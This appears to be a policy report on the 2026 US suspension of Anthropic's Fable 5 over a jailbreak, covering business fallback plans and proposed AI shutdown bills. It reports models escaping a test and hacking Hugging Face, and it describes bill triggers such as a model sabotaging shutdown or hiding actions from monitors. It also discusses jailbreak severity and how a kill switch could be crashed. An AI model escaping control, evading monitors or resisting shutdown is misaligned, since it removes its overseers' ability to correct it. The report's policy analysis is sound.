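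For the chat and the claims, the firm needs a second model from another provider, with the account, billing and security approval already in place. OM Concepts' *Plan for the model going away*, a small firm's advice to other businesses, suggests running twenty real cases through the candidate and counting retries, human corrections and the cost of each accepted answer. Twenty cases will reveal a bad mismatch, but they can't show that a model is reliable. Even if the substitute gets all twenty right, its true failure rate could be nearly 14%, at 95% confidence. The firm would need about 300 cases without a failure to be equally confident that the rate was below 1%. Twenty cases may be enough for chat answers, but the agent that pays claims should be tested on about 300.

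Correcting a substitute model's mistakes can cost more than running it. Suppose each claim takes 15,000 output tokens, the word fragments providers charge for. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million tokens, the firm's 2,000 daily claims would cost $1,500, compared with $750 for Opus 4.8. But if staff have to correct an extra 5% of the cheaper model's answers, at six minutes each, the firm needs ten more hours of work every day. OM Concepts says a fallback that costs five times as much as the usual model is acceptable for a week but not permanently.

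A firm that downloads the weights of an open-weight model in advance can still run it if every hosted provider becomes unavailable. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.2 fits in the memory of a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, that server costs $576 a day, less than the Fable 5 bill. The firm would also need engineers who can run it, and some insurers may refuse to let a Chinese model handle their claims even on an American server. The loss of quality varies too much between tasks to judge from published scores, so the firm should run the same 300 cases on the open model. A smaller open model may be good enough for the chat but too weak for the claims.

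The firm should keep its own copies of its prompts, test cases, accepted answers and logs. If it stores them only in the provider's dashboard, it may lose them, or at least have to search for them, when the model is withdrawn. It should also adapt its prompts to a replacement model in advance. Engineers write prompts to suit one model, and another may phrase a request to the payment system slightly differently. The software might then report success although no payment went out, so tests should check the insurer's records as well as the program's status message.

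The agent is the most dangerous part to switch to a second model. After each step, it should record what it has done in a log stored outside the model, and each payment should carry a unique number so that the bank rejects duplicates. When the model becomes unavailable, the software should freeze unfinished jobs. A person can then compare the log with the insurer's records, undo or complete any half-finished change, and restart the job on the second model, which should receive the verified record rather than the first model's plan.

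The firm must also decide when to return to the original model. Cosmic's customers stayed on Opus 4.8 until they switched back themselves. This is a sensible default because a model that returns after emergency repairs may behave differently, as Fable 5 did. Greenberg Traurig also advises recording when access stopped and which substitute took over, which would help if a client or regulator later questions a decision made during the outage. Once a quarter, the firm could turn off its main model for an hour to find out what fails.

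### When the order covers more than one model

In June the easiest fallback was Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, because Lutnick had named only two models. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces Amazon's notice assuring customers that they could keep using every other model "in full confidence". A broader order would make some of the firm's preparations ineffective.

| What the order stops | Older model, same provider | Frontier model, another US provider | Open-weight model on the firm's own servers |
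|---|---|---|---|
| One named model | Works | Works | Works |
| Everything from one provider | Fails | Works | Works |
| All hosted US frontier models | Works if officials don't count it as frontier | Fails | Works |
| Foreigners' use of any hosted US model | Fails for foreign users | Fails for foreign users | Works |
| Any use of models above a set size or ability | Works if below the line | Fails | Runs, but using it may be illegal |

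The standard advice is to add a second American provider, but that covers only the risks in the first two rows. For a customer in Portugal, a ban on foreigners using American models is the more serious risk, and a European provider would be a better backup than a second one from California. An American firm is less exposed to that ban, though in June it would have lost the model anyway. No technical measure solves the problem in the last row. The firm would have to fall back on a weaker model or on people, so it should know how many claims its staff could process by hand.

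### What providers have to arrange

A provider has to know more about its users if it wants to avoid cutting all of them off, but its customers are pressing it to know less. Business customers disliked Anthropic's rule of keeping Fable 5 users' prompts and answers for 30 days. In August, OpenAI announced a system that keeps no such data, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, and in November Anthropic partly relaxed its rule.

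Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, describes a new arrangement in which business customers still keep the data for 30 days but store it in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the data for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds any, both the customer and Anthropic receive an alert, but Anthropic can't read the conversation. More than 100 customers, including investment banks and law firms, helped develop the arrangement. The system protects confidential work, but if officials ask Anthropic what a suspicious customer was doing, the company may have to refer them to the customer.

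Nationality is a separate problem because prompts don't reveal it. Collecting passports from hundreds of millions of people would attract thieves and drive away anyone who wants to use a chatbot anonymously. Business accounts allow a less intrusive method. An employer already knows, or can find out, which of its staff count as foreign under the export rules, and could send the provider a yes or no through its login system without sharing any documents. This would have let Anthropic keep many American companies connected in June if BIS had accepted the employers' word. It would not help individual users, such as students with free accounts.

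Providers also have to make sure they can still repair a model while an order is in force. The June order shut Anthropic's foreign employees out of Mythos 5 during two weeks of repair work, until the letter of 26 June that Reddie quotes restored their access. A provider can prepare a repair team made up entirely of US persons, a category that includes citizens, permanent residents and refugees. It can't safely limit the team to citizens, because American employment law generally forbids such discrimination. Providers can also draft licence applications for key foreign engineers in advance, although BIS may take weeks to decide them.

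Releasing a model in stages limits the damage from a withdrawal order and makes it easier to readmit users, as with Mythos 5's short list of customers. A provider could open a new model to verified businesses first and to the public a few weeks later, so that fewer people depend on it while its safeguards are least proven. But the small group will find fewer jailbreaks than the public would, so a wide release will still expose new ones.

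The provider's warnings to customers could be faster and clearer. Anthropic normally gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. In June its notice came hours after the letter, and programs that requested Fable 5 got an error, according to a copy of its instructions to developers in *Suspending Fable 5 access*. Many programs respond to an error by trying again, which can work after a brief fault but not after a withdrawal. If a provider returned web error code 451, which means that content is unavailable for legal reasons, customers' software could switch to its fallback at once.

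Cloud resellers need the same preparation. Amazon acted on Anthropic's request within about half an hour of Anthropic's public notice, which suggests that the companies could coordinate quickly. The provider should agree with each reseller in advance who can give the instruction, how the reseller will check that it is genuine, and who will tell customers. Without that check, someone impersonating the provider could get the model removed from the reseller's data centres.

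### The price of reporting a flaw

Amazon, whose report was apparently the basis for the order, had conflicting interests, as The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* pointed out. It lost money from the shutdown as Anthropic's investor and reseller, but it also develops competing models. A competitor with no stake in Anthropic could only have gained. Since June, every laboratory has known that a phone call reporting a jailbreak might take a competitor's best model off the market for weeks.

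A provider that finds a flaw in its own model faces the opposite temptation, to keep quiet. Suppose the model earns $10 million a day and a shutdown would last 19 days, costing $190 million. If reporting the flaw carries a 10% chance of a shutdown, the expected cost is $19 million. If the provider repairs the flaw quietly and there is a 5% chance that somebody else exposes it, with the same result, the expected cost is $9.5 million. Keeping quiet is cheaper unless concealment would at least double the eventual loss. The percentages are invented, but if the loss is the same either way, keeping quiet is cheaper whenever it makes a shutdown less likely than reporting does.

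Anthropic has promised the government that it will report significant jailbreaks and share each new safeguard so that officials can test it. It has also opened a programme on HackerOne, where researchers report security flaws, and is creating a team to watch for reports around the clock. Its proposed severity scale would help to decide which jailbreaks are significant, based on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

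Amazon's technique shows how people could still disagree about a jailbreak's severity under a scale like this. It scores low on the first test, since eight other models wrote the same exploit, and apparently low on the second. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which almost anyone could think of and do. Officials who cared most about the last two tests could have called it serious. A provider that scores jailbreaks of its own model also has a reason to score them low.

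American pilots can confidentially report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. This works because pilots fear the penalty. An AI provider fears having its model withdrawn, which is more like having an aircraft grounded, and no regulator would promise to leave an unsafe aircraft flying because its owner had been honest. A provider could reasonably ask for a fixed time to repair a reported flaw before officials act. Lutnick gave Anthropic no such assurance in his letter of 30 June, and a jailbreak that Anthropic itself reports could count as the change of circumstances that lets the Commerce Department reimpose its controls.

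## Who should be able to order a shutdown, on what evidence and by what procedure?

Current law lets the commerce secretary decide whether a provider that reports a flaw in its own model gets time to repair it. In July 2026 members of the House introduced two bills that would replace this discretion with a written procedure. Three senators have been negotiating another bill, and Anthropic has drafted its own. The proposals differ most on whether a court should approve a shutdown beforehand or only review it afterwards.

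### Homeland Security and the AI Kill Switch Act

Escaped OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, hacked Hugging Face, and the hack quickly led to a bill in Congress. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cited the hack and the June shutdown as problems the bill would address.

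The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make large AI companies keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users, or suspend a single account or pattern of use. If the secretary of homeland security determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the secretary could order a company to use any of these controls, in proportion to the incident. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their agreement.

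A covered incident must have already happened, outside structured testing. Examples include a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or doing something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. The definition also includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

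Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to the Fable 5 case, but the bill would probably not have allowed the June order. Amazon's researchers found the bypass through testing, and the model did what they asked, so it is hard to argue that it was pursuing a goal of its own. Officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had also used the bypass. That would have been a better basis for the order, but the secretary would still have had to argue that a user's jailbreak counts as loss of control. The Hugging Face hack fits the definition more easily. It began in a test, but the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one.

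The trigger is very broad for models that misbehave on their own. An agent that exceeds its operator's spending limit and hides the purchases from a monitoring system has arguably met two of the definitions, even if the purchases came to $40. The main restraint is the proportionality requirement, and the secretary would judge that too.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. The order would have no end date. The company would have to preserve the weights, so the model could be redeployed, and tell users how the order affected them.

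A company that disobeyed an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $180 million a day in the third quarter, so a company of that size could pay the maximum and still keep most of its revenue. The government's stronger option would be to sue and ask a judge to enforce the order.

### Commerce and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on the same day, according to Rep. Obernolte's office (2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would give the shutdown power to the commerce secretary and cover any developer that has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of the developer's revenue.

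The secretary could act only against an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk, foreseeable and material, that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The danger must also come from the model helping someone build a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon with assistance that is not publicly available, from its committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or from its escaping control.

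The secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A secretary who thought the danger left no time for that would have to explain why in writing.

Suppose Lutnick had served a provisional order under this procedure on 12 June 2026 and Anthropic had asked for a hearing that evening. The department would have had to hand over the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. In federal contracting law, that phrase means roughly enough information for a reasonable belief, which is a low bar. The department would have had 30 days to decide, until 12 July, which was eleven days after customers actually got Fable 5 back. The order would have lapsed by 27 July at the latest.

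Courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A secretary who withdrew a provisional order after 19 days, or let it lapse after 45, might therefore never have to defend the evidence before a judge. Anthropic's quickest formal remedy would have been an application to cancel the order, which the secretary must answer within 14 days.

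A final order needs a written finding, lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding. A federal trial court in Washington could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Anyone who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to 10 years, which executives would probably fear more than the civil penalty of $10 million a day.

The bill limits an order to the danger much better than the June letter did. The secretary could restrict particular users, purposes or channels, or let a service continue as long as a named safeguard was in place. With these powers, Lutnick could have ordered Anthropic in June to block all cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 until it had repaired the classifier, and customers could have kept using the model for spreadsheets. Each order would have to state what would end it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The order would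 also bind companies that knowingly help the developer violate it, which could include a cloud reseller.

### A judge first: the Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, are negotiating an AI bill in the Senate. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that their draft would let the government block the release of certain models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care, a legal duty to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. The senators had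 not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

In its first proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) suggested in June that an agency could act when a developer had failed to publish a required risk report, or when an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to seek every remedy in court and forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. For imminent dangers, Anthropic suggested either faster lawsuits or provisional measures that would end unless a court upheld them.

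In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices a draft bill. Under the bill, as described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other department or official could suspend one. The judge could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

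Many people who had asked for legislation were angry. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the department would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would not defer to the department's view. The judge would also have to weigh the harm a shutdown would do to the developer, but would not be told to weigh the harm of leaving the model on. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways.

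Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the company would revisit it, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
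| Who is covered | Firms earning at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Any developer of a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Makers of the most advanced models | Large developers; the June framework proposed over 10²⁵ operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending |
| Trigger | An incident that has already happened | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A model that officials judge unsafe | Same figures as the FRONTIER Act, from three named causes |
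| Decision-maker | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary | The government; details unsettled | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Standard of proof | None specified | Preliminary determination, then "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Not public | Commerce must persuade the judge, without deference |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | Not public | Not reported |
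| Appeal | To the secretary within 48 hours; to the appeals court within 60 days | Hearing at Commerce; courts only after a final order | Federal court | Presumably the appeals court |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison | Not public | Fines tied to worldwide revenue, in the June framework |

In early December 2026, none of these proposals was close to becoming law. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917, was introduced on 23 July, according to its official record, and has had no known vote. LegiScan (2026) lists the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

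In September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that the senators might introduce their draft the following week, but there is no sign that they did. Disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold, according to Punchbowl reporting summarised in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*. The company wanted public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. Anthropic's own bill was still "an early, private draft" in November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), and Cimino has promised to change it.

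Democrats won both chambers in November, so the next Congress will start from a different position. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state AI laws that are weaker than the federal one.

### What can officials know in time?

On 12 June officials had Amazon's report, the results of whatever testing they had managed in three days, and perhaps intelligence about the Chinese group. Anthropic had the weights, the usage records and a strong commercial reason to conclude that the problem was minor. A judge asked to rule that afternoon would have had to choose between two interested parties, one of which would not provide its evidence in writing.

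More testing helps, but it can't easily prove that a jailbreak is harmless. If testers try a technique on 100 difficult hacking tasks and it fails every time, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, if each attempt is independent. Testers therefore have to make many more attempts than an attacker would. Automated tests can run thousands of attempts a day, but somebody still has to choose tasks that represent a real attack and check whether the answers work.

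The Kill Switch Act avoids much of this difficulty by requiring an incident that has already happened, since investigators can examine records of what a model did. By then, however, somebody may already have been hurt. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to predict, and it sensibly constrains the prediction. If the Commerce Department has published methods for judging such risks, the secretary must apply them and attach the results to a final order. But the secretary can issue a provisional order without this assessment, and has nothing to apply to a final order if no methods have been published. Congress could close the second gap by making publication compulsory.

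Independent evaluators could supply evidence that doesn't come from the developer or a rival. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to retain licensed evaluators with continuing access to their records. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Anthropic's October draft sets the same deadline, but evaluators would only have to register with the department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Bullock warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic's June framework had proposed exploring licences and assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random.

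In the Fable 5 case, evaluators would have been most useful after the launch, when one that already knew the model could have tested Amazon's technique over the weekend of 13 June and reported to both sides. They would probably have made little difference before the launch, since several outside testers had already examined the model's safeguards.

### Scoring the Amazon jailbreak

Officials and companies also need to agree on what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic is developing a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools, including weaker AI models, can already do (*capability gain*), how many attack tasks it opens up (*breadth*), how easy it is to use (*ease of weaponisation*) and how easy it is to find (*discoverability*).

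| Criterion | Anthropic's claims about the Amazon finding | The government's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None: eight other models wrote the same exploit | Large: the bypass gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos |
| Breadth | Narrow: routine defensive work only | Wide, if Mythos-level abilities were open to the user |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low risk: minor, known flaws and one demonstration | High: David Sacks spoke of an operable cyber weapon |
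| Discoverability | Not disputed; Anthropic described the method as asking the model to read code and fix it | High, if a group linked to China already had it |

Ease of weaponisation is the hardest of the four to score. Getting the code was easy, but a criminal would have needed to do much more work to turn a demonstration against a known flaw into a damaging attack.

The result depends on how the scores are combined, and Anthropic's outline has no formula. Suppose each criterion is scored from 0 to 4 and, on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding gets 0 for gain, 1 for breadth, 2 for ease and 4 for discoverability. Adding the scores gives 7 out of 16, which looks moderately serious, while multiplying them gives zero. Multiplication makes more sense, because a technique that adds nothing to what attackers can already do is harmless however many people learn it. If the government was right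 about Mythos-level abilities, the gain score would be 4, and an easily found technique would be an emergency under either method.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about the first score, and officials have published no evidence that the technique would have worked on harder tasks. Proof that attackers were using it would raise that score only if they had succeeded against hard targets, not if they had merely obtained the same routine code.

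### Dangerous compared with what?

Anthropic's first criterion counts other AI models among the existing tools, but the FRONTIER Act may not. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that is available in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer could cite a textbook or a hacking website but not a rival's chatbot. Another part of the definition covers only assistance "that is not publicly available", and Anthropic would surely argue that an exploit anyone can get from GPT-5.5 is publicly available. The secretary would reply that Congress deliberately excluded that comparison, and a court would have to decide.

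There is a good case for considering whether rival models have the same capability before ordering a shutdown. A shutdown is worthwhile only if it makes an attack harder, and removing one of nine models that write the same exploit hardly does so. One of the nine came from Moonshot, whose Kimi K2.7-Code has published weights that no American order can recall. Ignoring the other models also puts the whole burden of an industry-wide risk on one company and its customers.

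But if every developer can defend its model by pointing to the others, no model will count as too dangerous. Suppose each new release makes an attacker 10% more effective than the best model already available. After ten releases, attackers are about two and a half times as effective, though no single release looked like much of a change. A developer could also benefit from a competitor's carelessness, because one badly protected model would lower the standard for all the rest.

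A better test compares a model with what would still be available if the government used its powers evenly. Published weights, search engines and textbooks would remain, so officials should count them. Because officials can also restrict rival hosted models, the availability of those models is not a reason to leave the first one alone. If nine hosted models share a dangerous ability, the government should deal with all nine, perhaps by making each provider block it. In the Amazon case, this test gives the same answer as Anthropic's, provided people can download the version of Kimi that wrote the exploit.

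### Order first or hearing first?

Mowshowitz argues that blocking a model must follow the principle "take it down first and we argue about it later", because some AI failures might be impossible to undo. Cimino compares Anthropic's preferred court procedure with how American law handles urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz points out that under the workplace law a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notifying the employer, so even Cimino's example allows action before the other side is heard.

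Going to a judge can be quick. Lutnick's letter arrived more than four hours after officials first asked Anthropic to take the models down, and federal judges can decide emergency requests within that time. Under the ordinary federal rules, a restraining order issued without notice lasts up to 14 days and can usually be extended once for the same period. Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly 19 days, so the government would have had to return to the judge and explain what had changed. The weakness of Anthropic's October draft is its standard of proof, which a department could seldom meet in an afternoon.

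Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft before an investigation is finished. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after its second fatal crash, when satellite data and wreckage suggested that the two accidents had a common cause. The order was public and applied to every American airline flying the aircraft, and the agency lifted it 20 months later, after Boeing had changed the software. The agency could rely on published safety standards and on evidence from two crashes that killed 346 people. Officials who oversee AI have neither, which is a reason to let them act on less evidence but for a much shorter time.

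A reasonable compromise would let the commerce secretary issue an order immediately, with written reasons. The order would expire after about a week unless a judge extended it. The judge could apply a low standard of proof at first and a higher one at each renewal. The FRONTIER Act has the right sequence, similar to the emergency route to a recall request under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act. But 45 days is a long time for customers to wait when a repair may take two weeks.

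### Secret evidence

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in June that the administration had forced major models to shut down "without any public explanation". Officials had a reasonable excuse for some of the secrecy, since publishing a working jailbreak would give it to attackers, and publishing intelligence about the Chinese group might reveal how the government learned of it.

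Neither concern prevents officials from describing the risk in general terms. Anthropic did so on 30 June, when it explained Amazon's findings without printing the prompts. Officials could have told the public in June what kind of ability worried them and what Anthropic had to fix.

The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to send Congress a copy of any order within three days, with a classified annex if necessary. It would also require the secretary to publish final orders, with a justification for each redaction. But it wouldn't require publication of provisional orders, so the public might never see the reasons for a shutdown as short as Fable 5's. The Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress but set no deadline, and it would exempt companies' confidential submissions from freedom of information laws. Either bill could easily require a short public summary within a day or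 two, which customers need to judge whether to wait or move to another model.

### A power in political hands

Anthropic has unusually good evidence that an administration can use a security power against a company it dislikes. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's supply-chain label on the company. She found that the stated security reason appeared to be a pretext, according to AI Law Wiki's *News March 26 2026* (2026). The appeals court in Washington later sided with the Pentagon on a different law, so the courts have not treated every action against Anthropic as retaliation. But the same administration sent the June letter, and a company in Anthropic's position could not have known whether that letter was retaliation.

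Both House bills would leave the first decision to a member of the president's cabinet. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary for AI security, but the commerce secretary would appoint that official and could ignore the under secretary's advice. The Kill Switch Act would involve three senior officials, all of whom the president can dismiss. Bullock, who wants stronger laws than Anthropic does, conceded that emergency shutdown powers are among the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes.

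Anthropic's June framework proposed a useful safeguard against this. An agency would hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standards, and no developer would gain or lose for reasons unrelated to its models. Officials who wanted to stop Fable 5 would then have had to explain why they left the other eight models alone. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could make a similar argument in court, but only after a final order. Judges often treat unexplained differences in how similar cases are handled as arbitrary.

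Favouritism can also protect a company. An evaluator could refer a dangerous model to the secretary under the FRONTIER Act, and the secretary could ignore the referral because the developer was a political ally. None of the proposals clearly forces the government to act. Congress could require a written answer to every referral, with a copy to its committees, so that a refusal to act would at least be on record.

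### Who chose fifty deaths and a billion dollars?

In September, a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders that government and "not AI companies" should set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). In the October draft, a company that had just withdrawn a model under a government order proposed making such orders harder to issue, which seemed to confirm the coalition's fears.

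Cimino said the figures came directly from California law, though Anthropic had publicly supported that law. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. David Sacks attacked the draft from the opposite side, saying that its lower threshold for counting a model as frontier could catch much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), a Russian news report.

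Mowshowitz objected that the Hugging Face hack would not have met a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion, and Baker Botts noted that no disclosed incident had come near it. But the tests in the draft and the FRONTIER Act concern the harm a model might do next, and past harm is only evidence of that, which weakens these comparisons. A cyberattack can cost more than $1 billion. American officials put the cost of NotPetya, a Russian attack in 2017, at around $10 billion, but much of that was lost business, and the FRONTIER Act counts only damage to property or its loss.

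The bigger flaw is that the figures measure the size of a disaster but not its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths passes the threshold of 50, while an even chance of 40 deaths does not, although it means twenty expected deaths rather than ten. Both bills and the draft leave officials to decide how likely a catastrophe must be, though "imminent" suggests that a remote chance is not enough. A lower threshold for temporary, partial restrictions and a higher one for a full shutdown would fit the harms better. The Kill Switch Act takes a similar approach, with a scale of responses from slowing a model to switching it off.

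### The switch as a target

If the law requires every large provider to build an off switch, attackers will want to use it. A criminal could switch off a model that hospitals or banks depend on, or threaten to do so for a ransom. A foreign intelligence service might do the same in a crisis.

This objection has less force for hosted models, because providers can already shut them down. Anthropic and Amazon removed Fable 5 in one evening without any such law. The Kill Switch Act would not give officials direct control over a shutdown, since company staff would carry out the order. An attacker would have to break into the provider, as today, or forge a convincing government order. Providers can guard against forgery by confirming each order through a known contact and requiring two employees to approve a full shutdown.

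The bill does little to make providers take such precautions. It would require officials writing the rules to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems, but it sets no security standard for the switch itself. Providers would also have to decide what happens when the switch fails. If a public service copied OpenAI's internal switch, which refuses all requests when it fails, an attacker could take down the whole service by crashing the switch. If the service instead kept answering requests during a failure, a rogue model would have a reason to crash the switch.

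A company that publishes its model's weights could stop its own hosted service but not the copies others have downloaded, so a strict rule that it must be able to "shut down" the technology might amount to a ban on publishing large models. The bill tells the secretary to consider how a company releases its weights when updating the definitions, which leaves a major policy choice to an official.

### Do the existing powers suffice?

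The June order took effect in less than five hours, so the government can evidently act quickly without a new law. States also have powers. According to Mowshowitz, eight of them are suing OpenAI and have asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. Calvin argues that existing law may protect the public better than Anthropic's draft, which would bar states from suspending a model even to prevent an imminent catastrophe.

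Lieu's office took the June order as proof that the existing powers are inadequate, since the department had to "awkwardly use an export law". That law doesn't cover a model that endangers Americans without any foreign user, or one that a company uses only internally, as long as no foreign employee has access to it. It also doesn't give the company a right to a hearing or require notice to customers. A rule about who may receive exports is poorly suited to incidents like the Hugging Face hack, in which a model escaped from a test.

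A new law would improve on this only if officials had to use it. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to block any order that bypassed the Act. However, Cimino said Anthropic's proposal would leave export controls and other national security powers in place, which is hard to reconcile with the draft's reported ban on suspensions by anyone else.

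The FRONTIER Act also has a gap, because its exclusive procedure depends on the reason officials give. Lutnick's stated reason in June was that foreign military intelligence might use the models. He did not mention 50 deaths or $1 billion. A secretary who wanted to avoid the hearing could give the same reason, and the company would have to persuade a judge that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

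## Has the June 2026 order become a precedent?

The June 2026 order did not set a legal precedent, because it produced no court ruling that later judges must follow. Officials and companies use the word more loosely, for an action a government repeats or a threat that changes people's behaviour without being carried out. Two weeks after the order, officials repeated one part of it when they asked OpenAI to limit a new model to customers they had vetted. The order has had its most lasting effect as a threat, because the Commerce Department still claims the power and has reminded companies of it.

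### The law after June

No judge ruled on the order, because Legion LegalTech dropped its suit once customers had Fable 5 back. Government lawyers could cite the order as evidence that Commerce reads its powers to cover hosted models, but that would not help them much. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading, although a long-standing and consistent reading can still persuade them. Commerce's reading contradicts the advice on cloud services that BIS had given companies since 2009.

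Lutnick's later letters did not settle whether the June order has become a precedent. In his letter of 26 June he did little to explain why export controls were the right tool, as Reddie pointed out the next day. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement without conceding that he had lacked the power to impose it, so he could impose it again on the same doubtful basis.

Three days after the order, Hoefer described a slower way for it to become law. He argued that each enforcement decision becomes a precedent, and that the decisions accumulate until they work like a rule, without a public comment period. This happened with chips, when BIS followed its August 2022 letter to Nvidia with a general rule two months later. BIS has not done the same with models so far. By late November, it had published a rule on renting chips and deleted its only standing control on model weights.

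### Kessler before the House

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the order in July at a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to S&P Global, he said the letter needed no interagency review because the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications but don't have to sign off on an "is informed" letter. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's Andy Jassy had called the White House. When members asked whether BIS itself had evaluated the risks he gave as the basis for the letter, he said that was CAISI's job.

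That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers thought very highly of Fable 5's safeguards at launch. Kessler may have meant that a model with Mythos's abilities was too dangerous to offer to foreigners however well Anthropic guarded it, but Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic added a better classifier, which would not have met that concern.

Members of both parties objected. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, worried about ad hoc enforcement. Ami Bera, also a Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation, and his question about the next laboratory prompted Kessler's remark about the "tools at our disposal" for restricting models. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. BIS wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

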